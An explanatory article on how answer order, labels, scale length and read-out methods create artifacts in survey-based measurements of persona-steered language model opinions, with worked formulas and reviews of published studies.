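# How response format affects survey measurements of steered language model opinions

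## How a survey question becomes a steering score

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its replies to questions about gun laws, religion or immigration tend to lean in some direction, and deliberately changing that lean is called steering. Researchers steer a model with a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a described person, group or ideology), by training it further, or by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce a reply. To measure how far the steering moved the answers, many researchers use a method from social science, asking the model survey questions and scoring its responses.

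A steering score reflects both the steering and the response format, which is everything that determines how the model may answer and how the researcher reads the answer. The format includes the answer options, their order and labels, the instructions, the read-out and the coding. A response-format artifact is a difference in measured opinion that comes from the format rather than from the question's content or the steering. Most of the choices that produce these artifacts look routine, so it helps to follow a single question through the whole process.

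### The surveys

The idea of using a model as a stand-in for survey respondents slightly predates the scoring method. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, traces it to Argyle and colleagues, who launched the idea of the "silicon sample" and found that prompts describing a respondent's demographics could reproduce aggregate patterns in US political surveys. Two 2023 papers then introduced a general way to score a model against real people across hundreds of questions, and much of the later work follows their approach.

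*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. Pew ran the polls between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people in the United States. Because Pew publishes individual answers with demographic details, the dataset gives an answer distribution for each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

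Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did the same across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their GlobalOpinionQA dataset has 2,556 questions, with 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

Many studies also use the World Values Survey directly. According to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page, the survey has run in waves since 1981 in over 120 countries, and its eighth wave began in January 2024. Each participating country must interview a nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 adults. Model studies have mostly used the seventh wave, which covers 2017 to 2022. Its final data update came in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's notice *new dataset versions*.

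The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". As *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes, respondents pick one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of their answers places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. There is no human sample to compare this position with, which limits what a steering score based on the test can mean.

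### From the question to the number

Santurkar and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The answers are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", with "refused" as a fifth option.

Choosing an item also fixes part of the response format, because each item comes with its own scale, which has four points here and ten in much of the World Values Survey. Researchers also edit the items they choose. Santurkar and colleagues rewrote items that referred back to earlier ones and dropped those whose wording depended on a previous answer. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) left out World Values Survey questions about income, health and personal experience because models would probably decline them, which left 143 prompts. He also changed phrases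 such as "your life" to "human life". He points out that in this survey an interviewer listens to the respondent and records a number. A model that reads a scale and types a digit performs a somewhat different task from the people in the comparison sample.

Santurkar and colleagues then steer the model by placing one of three texts before the question. QA shows an earlier survey question on party affiliation with the answer "B" (Democrat) filled in. BIO supplies a sentence of self-description. PORTRAY tells the model to answer "as if in politics today, you considered yourself a Democrat". The QA version mixes steering with response format, because the model processes a lettered list answered with "B" just before it gets another lettered list. Some of the resulting shift could be a pull toward the letter B, unrelated to Democrats.

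Durmus and colleagues ask how someone from a named country would answer. This is a request to predict other people's answers, whereas PORTRAY is a request to play a part. Other steering methods need no persona. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares persona descriptions with changing the language of the prompt.

The options then go into the prompt in a particular order, each with a label. Models can favor an option because of its place in the list (position bias) or because of its letter or number (label bias). Santurkar and colleagues keep the survey's own order, reasoning that it conveys the scale, though an appendix repeats their unsteered analysis with shuffled options. Sometimes the order is wrong by accident. Durmus and colleagues print an example with a scale from 0 to 10 in which option A is "not important at all", B is 1, C is "very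 important" and D is 2, which puts the top of the scale between 1 and 2.

The prompt may also push the model to choose a position. A forced choice requires one of the listed positions and offers no neutral answer or way to decline. Durmus and colleagues come close to this in many of their items by starting the model's reply with "If had to select one of the options, my answer would be (", after which a letter is nearly the only sensible continuation. Some of their items do include "don't know" as a lettered option.

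Santurkar and colleagues read the model's answer from first-token probabilities, the probability the model gives to each option's label as the first token of its reply. For the gun question with the Democratic persona, their illustration shows log-probabilities of −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. Exponentiating these and dividing by their sum gives 55 percent for A, 45 percent for B and almost nothing for C and D. The calculation ignores every other way the reply might have begun, and it leaves out "refused", which the paper reports separately. The main alternative is to use the generated answer, the option the model names in the text it writes.

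Reading the probabilities of the answer options gives a whole distribution from one query. A generated answer gives only one option, so the researcher has to repeat the question and count the answers, or settle for one reply. Methods vary widely among the 25 studies in Libovický's overview of work that gives standardized surveys to language models. By a count of its entries, five studies read probabilities, three took only the model's most probable output, seven drew a single random sample, and eight drew several, up to 100. One of the remaining two does not specify its method. Nine of the 25 used personas.

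To compare the model with people, the researcher computes the share of the human group that chose each option, usually with survey weights that correct for who took part. A distance measure then turns the two distributions into one number, and again there is no standard. The studies in Libovický's overview use Wasserstein distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence, Jensen–Shannon distance, squared differences, correlation and plain accuracy, among others. Last, the researcher runs the same questions without the steering and takes the difference between the two scores.

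This subtraction removes the artifacts only if the format shifts the steered and unsteered scores by the same amount. Using the same format for both runs does not guarantee this, and the worked example below includes a case where the shifts differ.

### Alignment, steerability, gain and displacement

Santurkar and colleagues define the alignment score as follows, for a model's and a group's answer distributions over a set of questions:

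alignment = average over questions of [ 1 − W / (N − 1) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times scale steps moved that turns one distribution into the other. N is the number of options excluding "refused", so the largest possible distance is N − 1 and the score runs from 0 to 1. An option such as "neither" at the end of the list gets the average value of the other options.

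This distance accounts for the order of the scale. If every person in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" should count as closer than one that always answers "not at all". Many other measures score the two models as equally wrong, including Jensen–Shannon distance, which Durmus and colleagues subtract from 1 to get their similarity score.

For steering, the same paper defines a further quantity, which it calls steerability:

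steerability = average over questions of [ the highest alignment that QA, BIO or PORTRAY reaches on that question ]

Steerability is the average, across questions, of the highest score that any of the three prompts gets on each question, judged against the group's real answers. It can therefore be higher than the average for any single prompt. Suppose a study has two questions. BIO scores 0.70 and 0.80 on them, PORTRAY scores 0.80 and 0.70, and QA scores 0.75 on both. Every prompt averages 0.75, but steerability is 0.80. The unsteered score comes from only one prompt, so it doesn't get this advantage. Treating the difference between the two scores as the effect of steering means comparing the best of three attempts with a single attempt, which would tend to show an improvement even if the persona text only changed the answers at random.

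This is compatible with what Santurkar and colleagues concluded, and arguably strengthens it. They steered nine models toward 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and found that most models moved somewhat closer to the target group, while the gaps between well-represented and poorly represented groups remained. If the measure overstates the effect of steering, the true improvement is presumably even smaller than the modest one they found. The problem is more serious for anyone who ranks models by steerability, because taking the maximum raises the score more for a model whose answers vary with the wording of the prompt.

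Steerability is also a level, not a change. A model that already answered like the group before any persona prompt would score high on it. The steering gain is the change:

steering gain = alignment of the steered model − alignment of the unsteered model, on the same questions and in the same format

Plain displacement is the steered score minus the unsteered score on some axis, with no comparison to a human group. It is the usual measure for the Political Compass Test. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 200,000 short persona descriptions and recorded each model's positions on the test. They then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each description and measured the shift. Their baseline is therefore a model that already has a persona.

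With the left-libertarian label, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, moved 2.83 points to the economic right. Relative to the spread of its answers, this shift was larger than the economic shift from the right-authoritarian label. If only the size of the shift were reported, this movement in the wrong direction would look like a striking success.

Work on activations also uses displacement, but is a step further removed from surveys. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between the logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) for the wanted and unwanted answers, then subtracts the unsteered value from the steered one. The paper's "steerability score" is the slope of that difference as the researcher changes the strength of the intervention. Santurkar and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated quantity.

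### A worked example

Suppose a question has four ordered options, and a human group's answers split 40/30/20/10 percent across them. The unsteered model gives the reverse, 10/20/30/40, and after a persona prompt it gives 70/20/10/0.

On an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between two distributions' running totals. The group's running totals are 40, 70 and 90 percent, and the unsteered model's are 10, 30 and 60. The gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to a distance of 1.0. The steered model's totals are 70, 90 and 100, with gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its distance is 0.6. Dividing each distance by three and subtracting the result from one gives alignment scores of 0.67 for the unsteered model and 0.80 for the steered model, a steering gain of 0.13.

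The table adds two imaginary outcomes for comparison. Displacement is the change in the average answer, with the options numbered 1 to 4. The group's own average is 2.0.

| Model answers | Average answer | Distance from group | Alignment score | Steering gain | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 10/20/30/40 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Steered, 70/20/10/0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.13 | −1.6 |
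| Always option 1, 100/0/0/0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −2.0 |
| Even spread, 25/25/25/25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.5 |

The steered model overshot the group's average, moving 1.6 points when it needed to move one. If it had moved all the way to option 1, displacement would have been largest and the gain zero. Similar overshooting happens with real data. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent. That probability rose to 73.9 percent when they asked how someone from Russia would answer, whereas about 31 percent of Russian respondents chose that option.

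In the last row, a model that spreads its answers evenly, and so expresses no opinion, scores better than the steered model. Even spreading scores well because human groups' answers are also spread out, so a flat distribution is never very far from any of them. This plausibly helps explain why, in Santurkar and colleagues' unsteered scores, ada (350 million parameters) came out closer to both Democrats and Republicans than text-davinci-003, which is several hundred times larger and typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. Any format choice that concentrates or spreads out the answers will change the score, whether or not it changes which opinion the model favors.

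Reading the answer differently shows how large that effect can be. If the researcher records only the most probable option, the unsteered model counts as choosing option 4 100 percent of the time, with an alignment of 0.33, and the steered model as choosing option 1 100 percent of the time, with an alignment of 0.67. The steering gain is now 0.33, two and a half times what it was, although the model, persona prompt and underlying probabilities are the same.

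The distance measure also matters, though less in this example. When the score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance (base-2 logarithms), it rises from 0.608 to 0.685, a gain of 0.077. The two scales are not directly comparable, which is one reason to avoid comparing gains across papers.

### Two purposes

The right choice among these numbers depends on what the researcher wants to know, and researchers tend to conflate two purposes.

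One purpose is to predict how a human group would fill in a questionnaire. The target exists independently of the model, because Democrats did answer the gun question on that scale with those options. An odd format is acceptable if it makes the prediction more accurate. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) describes cases where there is broad agreement that simulation would be desirable, such as surveys that would expose human subjects to harmful content or trade secrets, but it calls the evidence on accuracy inconclusive.

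More recent evidence is not much more favorable. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 37 models as synthetic respondents and found them good enough to indicate the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but not good enough to replace a human sample. The best model scored 0.81 on the audit's scale. A statistical model given only other people's answers scored 0.82, and the human respondents' real answers scored 0.89.

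The other purpose is to describe what a steered model tells its users. A company may want to know whether its assistant shifts to the political right once a user mentions hunting. There is no human distribution to match in this case, and the standard is how the model behaves in ordinary conversation. Röttger and colleagues object to the survey method because people do raise controversial subjects with language models, but not typically in multiple-choice form. They recommend tests that resemble the expected use. A reply that declines to take sides is missing data for someone predicting questionnaire answers, but for someone describing a product it is a finding, perhaps the most important one.

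Studies motivated by the effect of model opinions on users often measure those opinions with multiple-choice questions. Bernardelle and colleagues are concerned that personalized assistants might slant what people read, but they score four fixed options because collecting open-ended answers at the scale of their experiment (more than 260 million responses) would have been computationally impractical. They therefore limit their claims to positions on the Political Compass Test. Santurkar and colleagues, who were also motivated by the effect of model opinions on users and society, left open whether alignment measured by multiple choice carries over to dialogue.

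## Order, labels and scale of the answer options

Opinion surveys have no correct answers, so a model that tends to pick the first option, or the option labeled A, will seem to hold whatever view the survey's designers put there. This bias is easier to see on exam questions, because a model that can answer a question correctly should pick the right option wherever it appears.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave 20 models multiple-choice tests and, for some models, moved every correct answer to the same letter. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, llama-30B got 53.1 percent right with the answers in their original positions, 68.2 percent when every correct answer was A, and 41.2 percent when every correct answer was D. The model then behind ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo, ranged from 60.9 percent (D) to 74.2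 percent (C). The favored letter varied even among models of one family trained on the same data, so no single correction would work for all models.

### Separating position from label

In an ordinary list, the letter B is always on the second line, so a preference for B looks the same as a preference for second place. To tell position bias from label bias, a researcher has to vary the labels and positions independently. Two options can be arranged in four ways. The percentages below are invented.

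| Arrangement | First line | Second line | Model answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Yes | B. No | 80% |
| Texts reversed | A. No | B. Yes | 30% |
| Labels reversed | B. Yes | A. No | 40% |
| Both reversed | B. No | A. Yes | 70% |

"Yes" is on the first line in the original and labels-reversed versions, which average 60 percent, and on the second line in the other two, which average 50 percent. Putting "yes" first therefore adds 10 points. "Yes" has the letter A in the original and both-reversed versions, which average 75 percent, and the letter B in the other two, which average 35 percent, so labeling it A adds 40 points. If the two biases simply add up, the average of all four versions, 55 percent, is the best estimate of how much the model favors "yes" itself.

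Someone who ran only the first two versions would see "yes" fall from 80 to 30 percent and would know that something about the list mattered, but not what. This two-version comparison is the most common test in the literature. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), for example, compares human and model ratings of the same short descriptions, and reverses the words attached to the rating numbers while leaving the numbers in place. The design is a sensible way to detect an artifact, but it cannot show whether the model was following an option's position in the list or its number.

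Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. In one experiment they shuffled the letters, so that B could appear on any line. In another they deleted the letters and had the model choose among the option texts. To measure imbalance, they computed a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, and so on, then took the standard deviation of those accuracies. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so the letters evidently caused most of the imbalance.

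When the option letters were removed, position bias nearly vanished in some models but stayed strong in others, including llama-30B. In two Llama 2 models, the imbalance rose slightly on two of the three tests, which suggests that position bias and the bias toward particular letters had been partly canceling each other. Telling gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and should be considered fairly did not help (6.1 points). Removing the letters usually made the models less accurate.

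### The preference for A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested how these habits affect survey results. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. These included base models, which have only learned to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. They read the answers from first-token probabilities, as the OpinionQA study did. They repeated each question with the answer texts in every possible order, capped at 5,000 orders for questions with more than six answers and at 50 for OpenAI's models. The letters stayed in alphabetical order down the page.

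If a model responds only to the texts, each letter should receive the same average probability over all these orders. Their measure of A-bias is the departure from that:

A-bias = average probability of answering "A" − 1 / number of options

Every model had a substantial bias toward answering A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which answered A almost regardless of the question. It was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the example of the survey's question about a person's sex, where GPT-2 seems to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on the order of the options.

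The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so this A-bias could still be a preference for the first option listed. To separate the two, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomized the order of the options and their letters independently in an appendix, collecting 3,000 response distributions per question from five families of older models. Position bias and label bias were both statistically significant on most questions. Position bias was considerably smaller in larger models, but label bias was common at every size.

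They also guessed that models favor the label "A" because it is a word that begins many English sentences, so models learn to expect it at the start of a line of text. "I" begins even more sentences, and when they relabeled option B as I, the small models switched their preference from A to I, which is good evidence for the guess. They then tried letters with more similar frequencies, beginning R, S, N and L. Label bias fell somewhat, but position bias rose in models of all sizes. Choosing neutral labels may therefore not fix the problem, because a model may rely more on one irrelevant cue when another is removed.

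### What is left after random ordering

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next averaged each model's answers over the different orders. They measured how evenly the averaged answers were spread over the options using normalized entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when all options are equally common.

With the answer options in their original order, larger models spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones on every question. The US population is almost evenly split on sex and very unevenly split on whether the person gave birth in the past year, but a given model's entropy, which measures how evenly its answers are spread, barely changed between the two questions. After averaging over option orders, the base models' entropy was close to 1 (evenly spread) on practically all questions, at all sizes. The apparent differences between the models' answers were mostly differences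 in how strongly they preferred a letter.

An average of 50 percent for "yes" across the two answer orders does not necessarily indicate a balanced opinion. A model that puts 90 percent on A whatever A stands for will put 90 percent on "yes" in one order and 10 percent in the other, which averages to 50. A model that is evenly divided between "yes" and "no" also averages 50. The result shows only that the texts of the options had little influence on the choice.

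Instruction-tuned models departed further from an even spread of answers, but mostly not in the direction of the American public. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. Instruction tuning did bring a clear improvement in models above 70 billion parameters.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their American Community Survey analysis with the opinion questions of OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, leaving out OpenAI's models because of cost, and found the same pattern. All the models they tested were closer to an even spread than to any of the demographic or national groups. The repeat matters because the American Community Survey asks for facts about a person, and a model with no information about that person may be right to spread its answers across the options.

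This undermines the usual reading of alignment scores, that a higher score means the model represents a group better. In the earlier worked example, a model that spread its answers evenly scored 0.83 against a group that split 40/30/20/10. The same answers score 0.63 against a more united group that splits 70/20/10/0, so the difference between the scores reflects only how divided each group is.

Real models produced much the same ranking. Across all the surveys, the more evenly a group's own answers were spread, the more "aligned" a model appeared to be with it, and the relation was roughly linear. The OpinionQA study had reported that base models were most aligned with lower-income people, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and that they represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, compared with other groups in the same demographic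 category, the well-represented groups had the most evenly spread answers and the poorly represented groups had the least. They call this a partial explanation, which seems right. Before any correction for order, three models did not fit the pattern on the OpinionQA questions: Llama 2 70B Chat and two instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. These had used the most computation in training, so capable models may have some real information about groups that weaker ones lack.

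None of these models had a political persona, and a persona might make the option texts matter. But the finding suggests another way that steering could appear to work when it hasn't. If a persona prompt only weakens a model's tendency to choose the letter A, its answers spread out and its alignment score will tend to rise. Researchers can check for this without extra experiments. If the Democratic persona also moves the model's answers closer to those of Republicans, this spreading is a likely reason.

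### Comparison with human respondents

People also show order effects, which survey methodologists have studied for decades. In a standard account, many respondents put in just enough effort to find an acceptable answer. They favor options near the top when they read a list (a primacy effect) and the last options when an interviewer reads it aloud (a recency effect). The A-bias resembles primacy, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that A kept its advantage even when it was not on the first line, which does not happen with a reader who stops early.

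Tjuatja and colleagues were among the first to test systematically whether models share human response biases. They changed survey questions in ways known to shift people's answers, such as reordering the options, changing the number of scale points and adding wording that invites agreement. They also made changes that people ignore, such as adding typing errors. Models generally did not behave like people. Some shifted significantly in the opposite direction from human respondents, and typing errors also changed their answers. This is evidence against treating a model's order effect as a realistic feature of a simulated respondent.

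Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, extended the approach to 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They used nine instruction-tuned models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each version of each question 25 times, for 167,400 answers in all. The prompt told the model to pick one option and return only its label. They expected the models to favor options listed first (a primacy effect), but all nine chose the same answer (such as "very important") more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5 percent to more than twentyfold (in Llama-3.1-8B). A proportional increase can be large simply because the model rarely chose the option in first place on the list, so the consistency across nine models is stronger evidence than the largest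 increase.

Two details of the design make the cause harder to identify. In the paper's printed example, "4 = Not important at all" moves up the list together with its number, which would make the effect one of position. The description of the method instead has the number 1 change from "very important" to "not important", so a pull toward certain numbers could also contribute. The question text in the example also still lists the options in their original order, so a model that sees the reversed list has just read the same options in the opposite order.

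Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for A using letters, mostly older models and first-token probabilities. Rupprecht and colleagues found a preference for the last option using numbers, newer instruction-tuned models and generated answers. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. In the experiment with rarer letters, position had more effect when the labels had less, which may help explain the conflict but doesn't predict which end of the list a model will favor. Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for the model and format they use.

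Larger models often give steadier answers, but size does not guarantee this. Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the order of the options and counted the questions on which the distribution of a model's 25 answers stayed exactly the same. Within the Llama family, the share of such questions rose from zero for the 1-billion-parameter model to 50 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 69 percent, but the much smaller Mistral-7B reached 68 percent. The criterion is strict, because a single changed answer out of 25 counts as a failure, and it does not measure how far the answers moved.

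### Scale length and the middle of the scale

Rupprecht and colleagues also added a middle category to scales with an even number of options and removed it from those with an odd number. This changed the answers to 40 percent of the questions for Llama-3.3-70B and 45 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which made it about as disruptive as reversing the list.

People tend to give answers closer to the center of a scale when it has a middle option. The larger models resembled people in this respect more than the small ones did. When a middle option was available, the average answers of Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B were closer to the center on scales of every length, while several smaller models reacted inconsistently or not at all. With eleven options, every model except Llama-3.2-1B chose the middle one significantly more often than any other. The effect on the average does not show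 whether a middle answer expresses neutrality.

The number of answer options can change a steering score. Suppose a persona moves a model from "disagree" to "agree" on a four-point scale. On a five-point scale, the same persona might move it from the middle option to "agree", half the distance from "disagree" to "agree". The steering effect would then look stronger on the four-point scale, although the prompt and the final answer are the same.

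Scale length also affects reproducibility. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro was less likely to repeat its original distribution on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore recommend shorter scales. That is reasonable advice for new questions, but a researcher comparing a model with existing human data has to use the scale from the original survey.

### How a habit becomes an ideology

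When a model favors certain answer positions or labels, the direction of the scale, often called its polarity, determines which political views the model appears to hold. In the World Values Survey's questions about what matters in life, such as family, 1 means "very important" and 4 means "not important at all". In its question about political self-placement, 1 is the left and 10 is the right. A model with a mild pull toward later options would therefore appear somewhat indifferent to family and somewhat right-wing. This apparent personality would come entirely from the questionnaire's layout.

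Agree-disagree questions are also prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims. The Political Compass Test consists entirely of such questions. Agreeing that a freer market makes for freer people counts as right-wing, while agreeing with the statement against turning drinking water into a commodity counts as left-wing. If a test has equal numbers of both kinds of statement, a habit of agreeing cancels out. Otherwise, it shifts the score toward the side with more statements.

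Code full agreement as +1 and full disagreement as −1. Let t be the model's actual lean to the right and h its tendency to agree with anything. On a statement where agreement is right-wing, the model's average answer is t + h. On a statement where agreement is left-wing, its answer is −t + h, which the scoring turns around to t − h. Averaging over the whole test gives

score = t + h × (R − L) / (R + L)

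where R and L are the numbers of statements on which agreement counts as right-wing and left-wing.

Suppose agreement counts as right-wing on seven of a test's ten statements and as left-wing on the other three. A model with no political lean agrees with 75 percent of each kind and disagrees with the rest, so its agreement rate minus its disagreement rate is 0.5. Multiplying this by the imbalance between the two kinds of statement, (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, gives a score of 0.2, which makes the model appear moderately right-wing. If a persona prompt raises its agreement to 90 percent on both kinds, the score becomes 0.32. A researcher would report a rightward shift of 0.12, although the model's lean is still zero. Having equal numbers of each kind would prevent this, but on a test that weights some statements more heavily than others, the total weights would have to be equal instead.

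Reversing the answer options does not reveal acquiescence, because "agree" means the same thing wherever it appears in the list. Detecting it requires pairs of statements that assert opposite things. If the list always begins with "strongly agree", a preference for the first option is also indistinguishable from acquiescence, and a preference for the last option looks like a tendency to disagree. A thorough test therefore has to reverse the options and the statements separately.

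Models can also be biased towards disagreeing. Bernardelle and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which models making yes-or-no decisions found it harder to say "yes" than "no". For a model with this bias, h in the formula would be negative, and the same unbalanced test would make the model look left-wing.

Acquiescence might also help explain why Qwen2.5-7B moved to the economic right under the label "left-libertarian". Two of the other three small models in Bernardelle and colleagues' study did the same, and all three also moved right under "right-authoritarian". The two labels should move a model in opposite directions if it is responding to their meaning, but would move it in the same direction if they only change its general willingness to agree and the economic statements are unbalanced. Alternatively, smaller models may misunderstand "left-libertarian", since libertarianism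 in American usage is associated with free markets. Comparing the overall rate of agreement under the two labels would help distinguish these explanations.

### Option order in steered models

A persona gives a model a reason to choose one answer over another, so it might override these habits. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* with two kinds of steering. They used persona prompts on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model further trained on Reddit posts by members of particular groups. Both covered the same ten groups, including Germans, women, older people, liberals and conservatives. The model answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times each, with the scale flipped in half of the samples. Williams and colleagues then converted all answers back to the original direction and rescaled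 them to run from 0 to 1.

The average answer fell by about 0.20, a fifth of the scale's length, when the scale was flipped. It fell for every group and both steering methods, which is the direction a bias toward later options would produce.

| Steered toward | Persona prompt: original | Persona prompt: flipped | OpinionGPT: original | OpinionGPT: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
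| Conservatives | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Germans | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| People from the Middle East | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

With persona prompts, the averages of all ten groups lie between 0.44 and about 0.50 in the original order and between 0.25 and 0.27 in the flipped order. Flipping the options moved the answers several times further than changing the persona did. These averages pool questions on unrelated subjects, so two groups with very different opinions could have similar averages. Even so, the liberal persona scores 0.04 higher than the conservative one in the original order and 0.01 lower in the flipped order.

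In the OpinionGPT columns, flipping the scale lowered the average by 0.13 for the conservative version and by 0.30 for the version trained on older people's posts. Because the order effect differs between groups, subtracting one group's score from another's would not remove it, even if both were measured in the same order. The Middle Eastern version scores slightly above the German one in the original order but clearly below it in the flipped order.

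When Williams and colleagues mixed the two orders, the persona-prompted model's answers were an average distance of 0.22 from those of the real groups, mostly measured by Wasserstein distance on the same 0 to 1 range. The shift of 0.20 in the model's average answer when the list was reversed implies a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.20 between the two orders. Reversing the list therefore changed the model's answers by about as much as they differed from the real groups' answers.

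Williams and colleagues attribute the effect to the base model and not to the steering, and they suspect that the small size of Phi-3-mini is partly to blame. Bernardelle and colleagues' data support the suspicion about size. They rearranged the four options of the Political Compass Test while their models answered as thousands of different personas, and they measured how far the average position moved. Set beside the shifts that their ideological labels produced, the results for the social axis look like this (positive numbers are more authoritarian, and the order column gives the average size of the movement without its direction):

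| Model | Changing the option order | Adding "left-libertarian" | Adding "right-authoritarian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.27 | −1.25 | +2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | −0.40 | +1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | −1.90 | +7.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.24 | −1.89 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.10 | −2.35 | +6.88 |

For Mistral-7B, rearranging four options had about as large an effect as telling the model that its persona was a left-libertarian. For Qwen2.5-7B, rearranging them had a larger effect than that label. In the three big models, the order effect was small compared with that of either persona label. Larger models were generally more stable, but the small Zephyr-7B was more stable than Llama-3.3-70B on a combined score for sensitivity to order (0.886 against 0.803). Mistral-7B did badly here but well in Rupprecht and colleagues' reversal test. The two tests used different questions, prompts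 and measures, and a model's robustness in one survey evidently does not transfer to the next.

Labels can matter as much as order when a model answers under a persona. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) ran four regressions on simulated survey answers to compare options written out in full with indexed options. Indexing had a statistically significant coefficient in all four, between −0.06 and −0.15, while reversing the written-out options had a significant coefficient in only one. The coefficients for the choice of model were much larger, ranging from about −1.3 for the smallest model to about +1.2 for one of the largest.

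Results from 2026 are more reassuring on average. *AuAu* (2026), which tested authoritarian attitudes in models including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, found that reversing fixed answer options raised scores by a mean of 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.13. *Stance Drift* (2026) reversed an agree-disagree list, and its main measure rose from 0.570 to 0.584, although position did have some effect on the underlying answers. Such averages can hide models or questions that moved in opposite directions, but they make it unlikely that the whole field's results depend on which end of the scale comes first.

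There is less evidence on the question that matters most for steering, whether option order changes the measured effect of a persona. Rupprecht and colleagues did not use personas and leave combining them with order changes to future work. Williams and colleagues report the flip test for their steered groups without an unsteered baseline. Bernardelle and colleagues varied the order before adding the ideological labels, so their figures show how far order moves the starting point but not whether it changes the size of the shift the labels produce. They also tried the labels on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a small comparison, but tested order only on their seven open-weight models. Label bias in current systems is the least certain, because the experiments that separate it from position bias used models from 2023 or earlier.

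## First-token probabilities and generated answers

Dominguez-Olmedo et al. and Rupprecht et al. may have found opposite biases partly because they read the models' answers in different ways. The label with the highest first-token probability is often not the option the model names in its generated answer.

### Four ways to read an answer

The earlier gun question showed how researchers use first-token probabilities. They rescale the labels' probabilities to add up to one:

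share of option o = P(label of o) / sum of P(label) over all options

Applying the softmax function to the labels' logits, which means exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, gives the same result. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models, describes studies that use these probabilities to infer traits, measure how spread out a model's answers are, or compare the probabilities with human data.

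Whole-answer scoring uses the full text of each option, such as "strongly agree", instead of its label. For an option made up of several tokens:

score of option o = exp( average over its tokens of log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens) )

Each option's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This equals one divided by the perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Dividing each option's score by the sum of all the scores gives its share.

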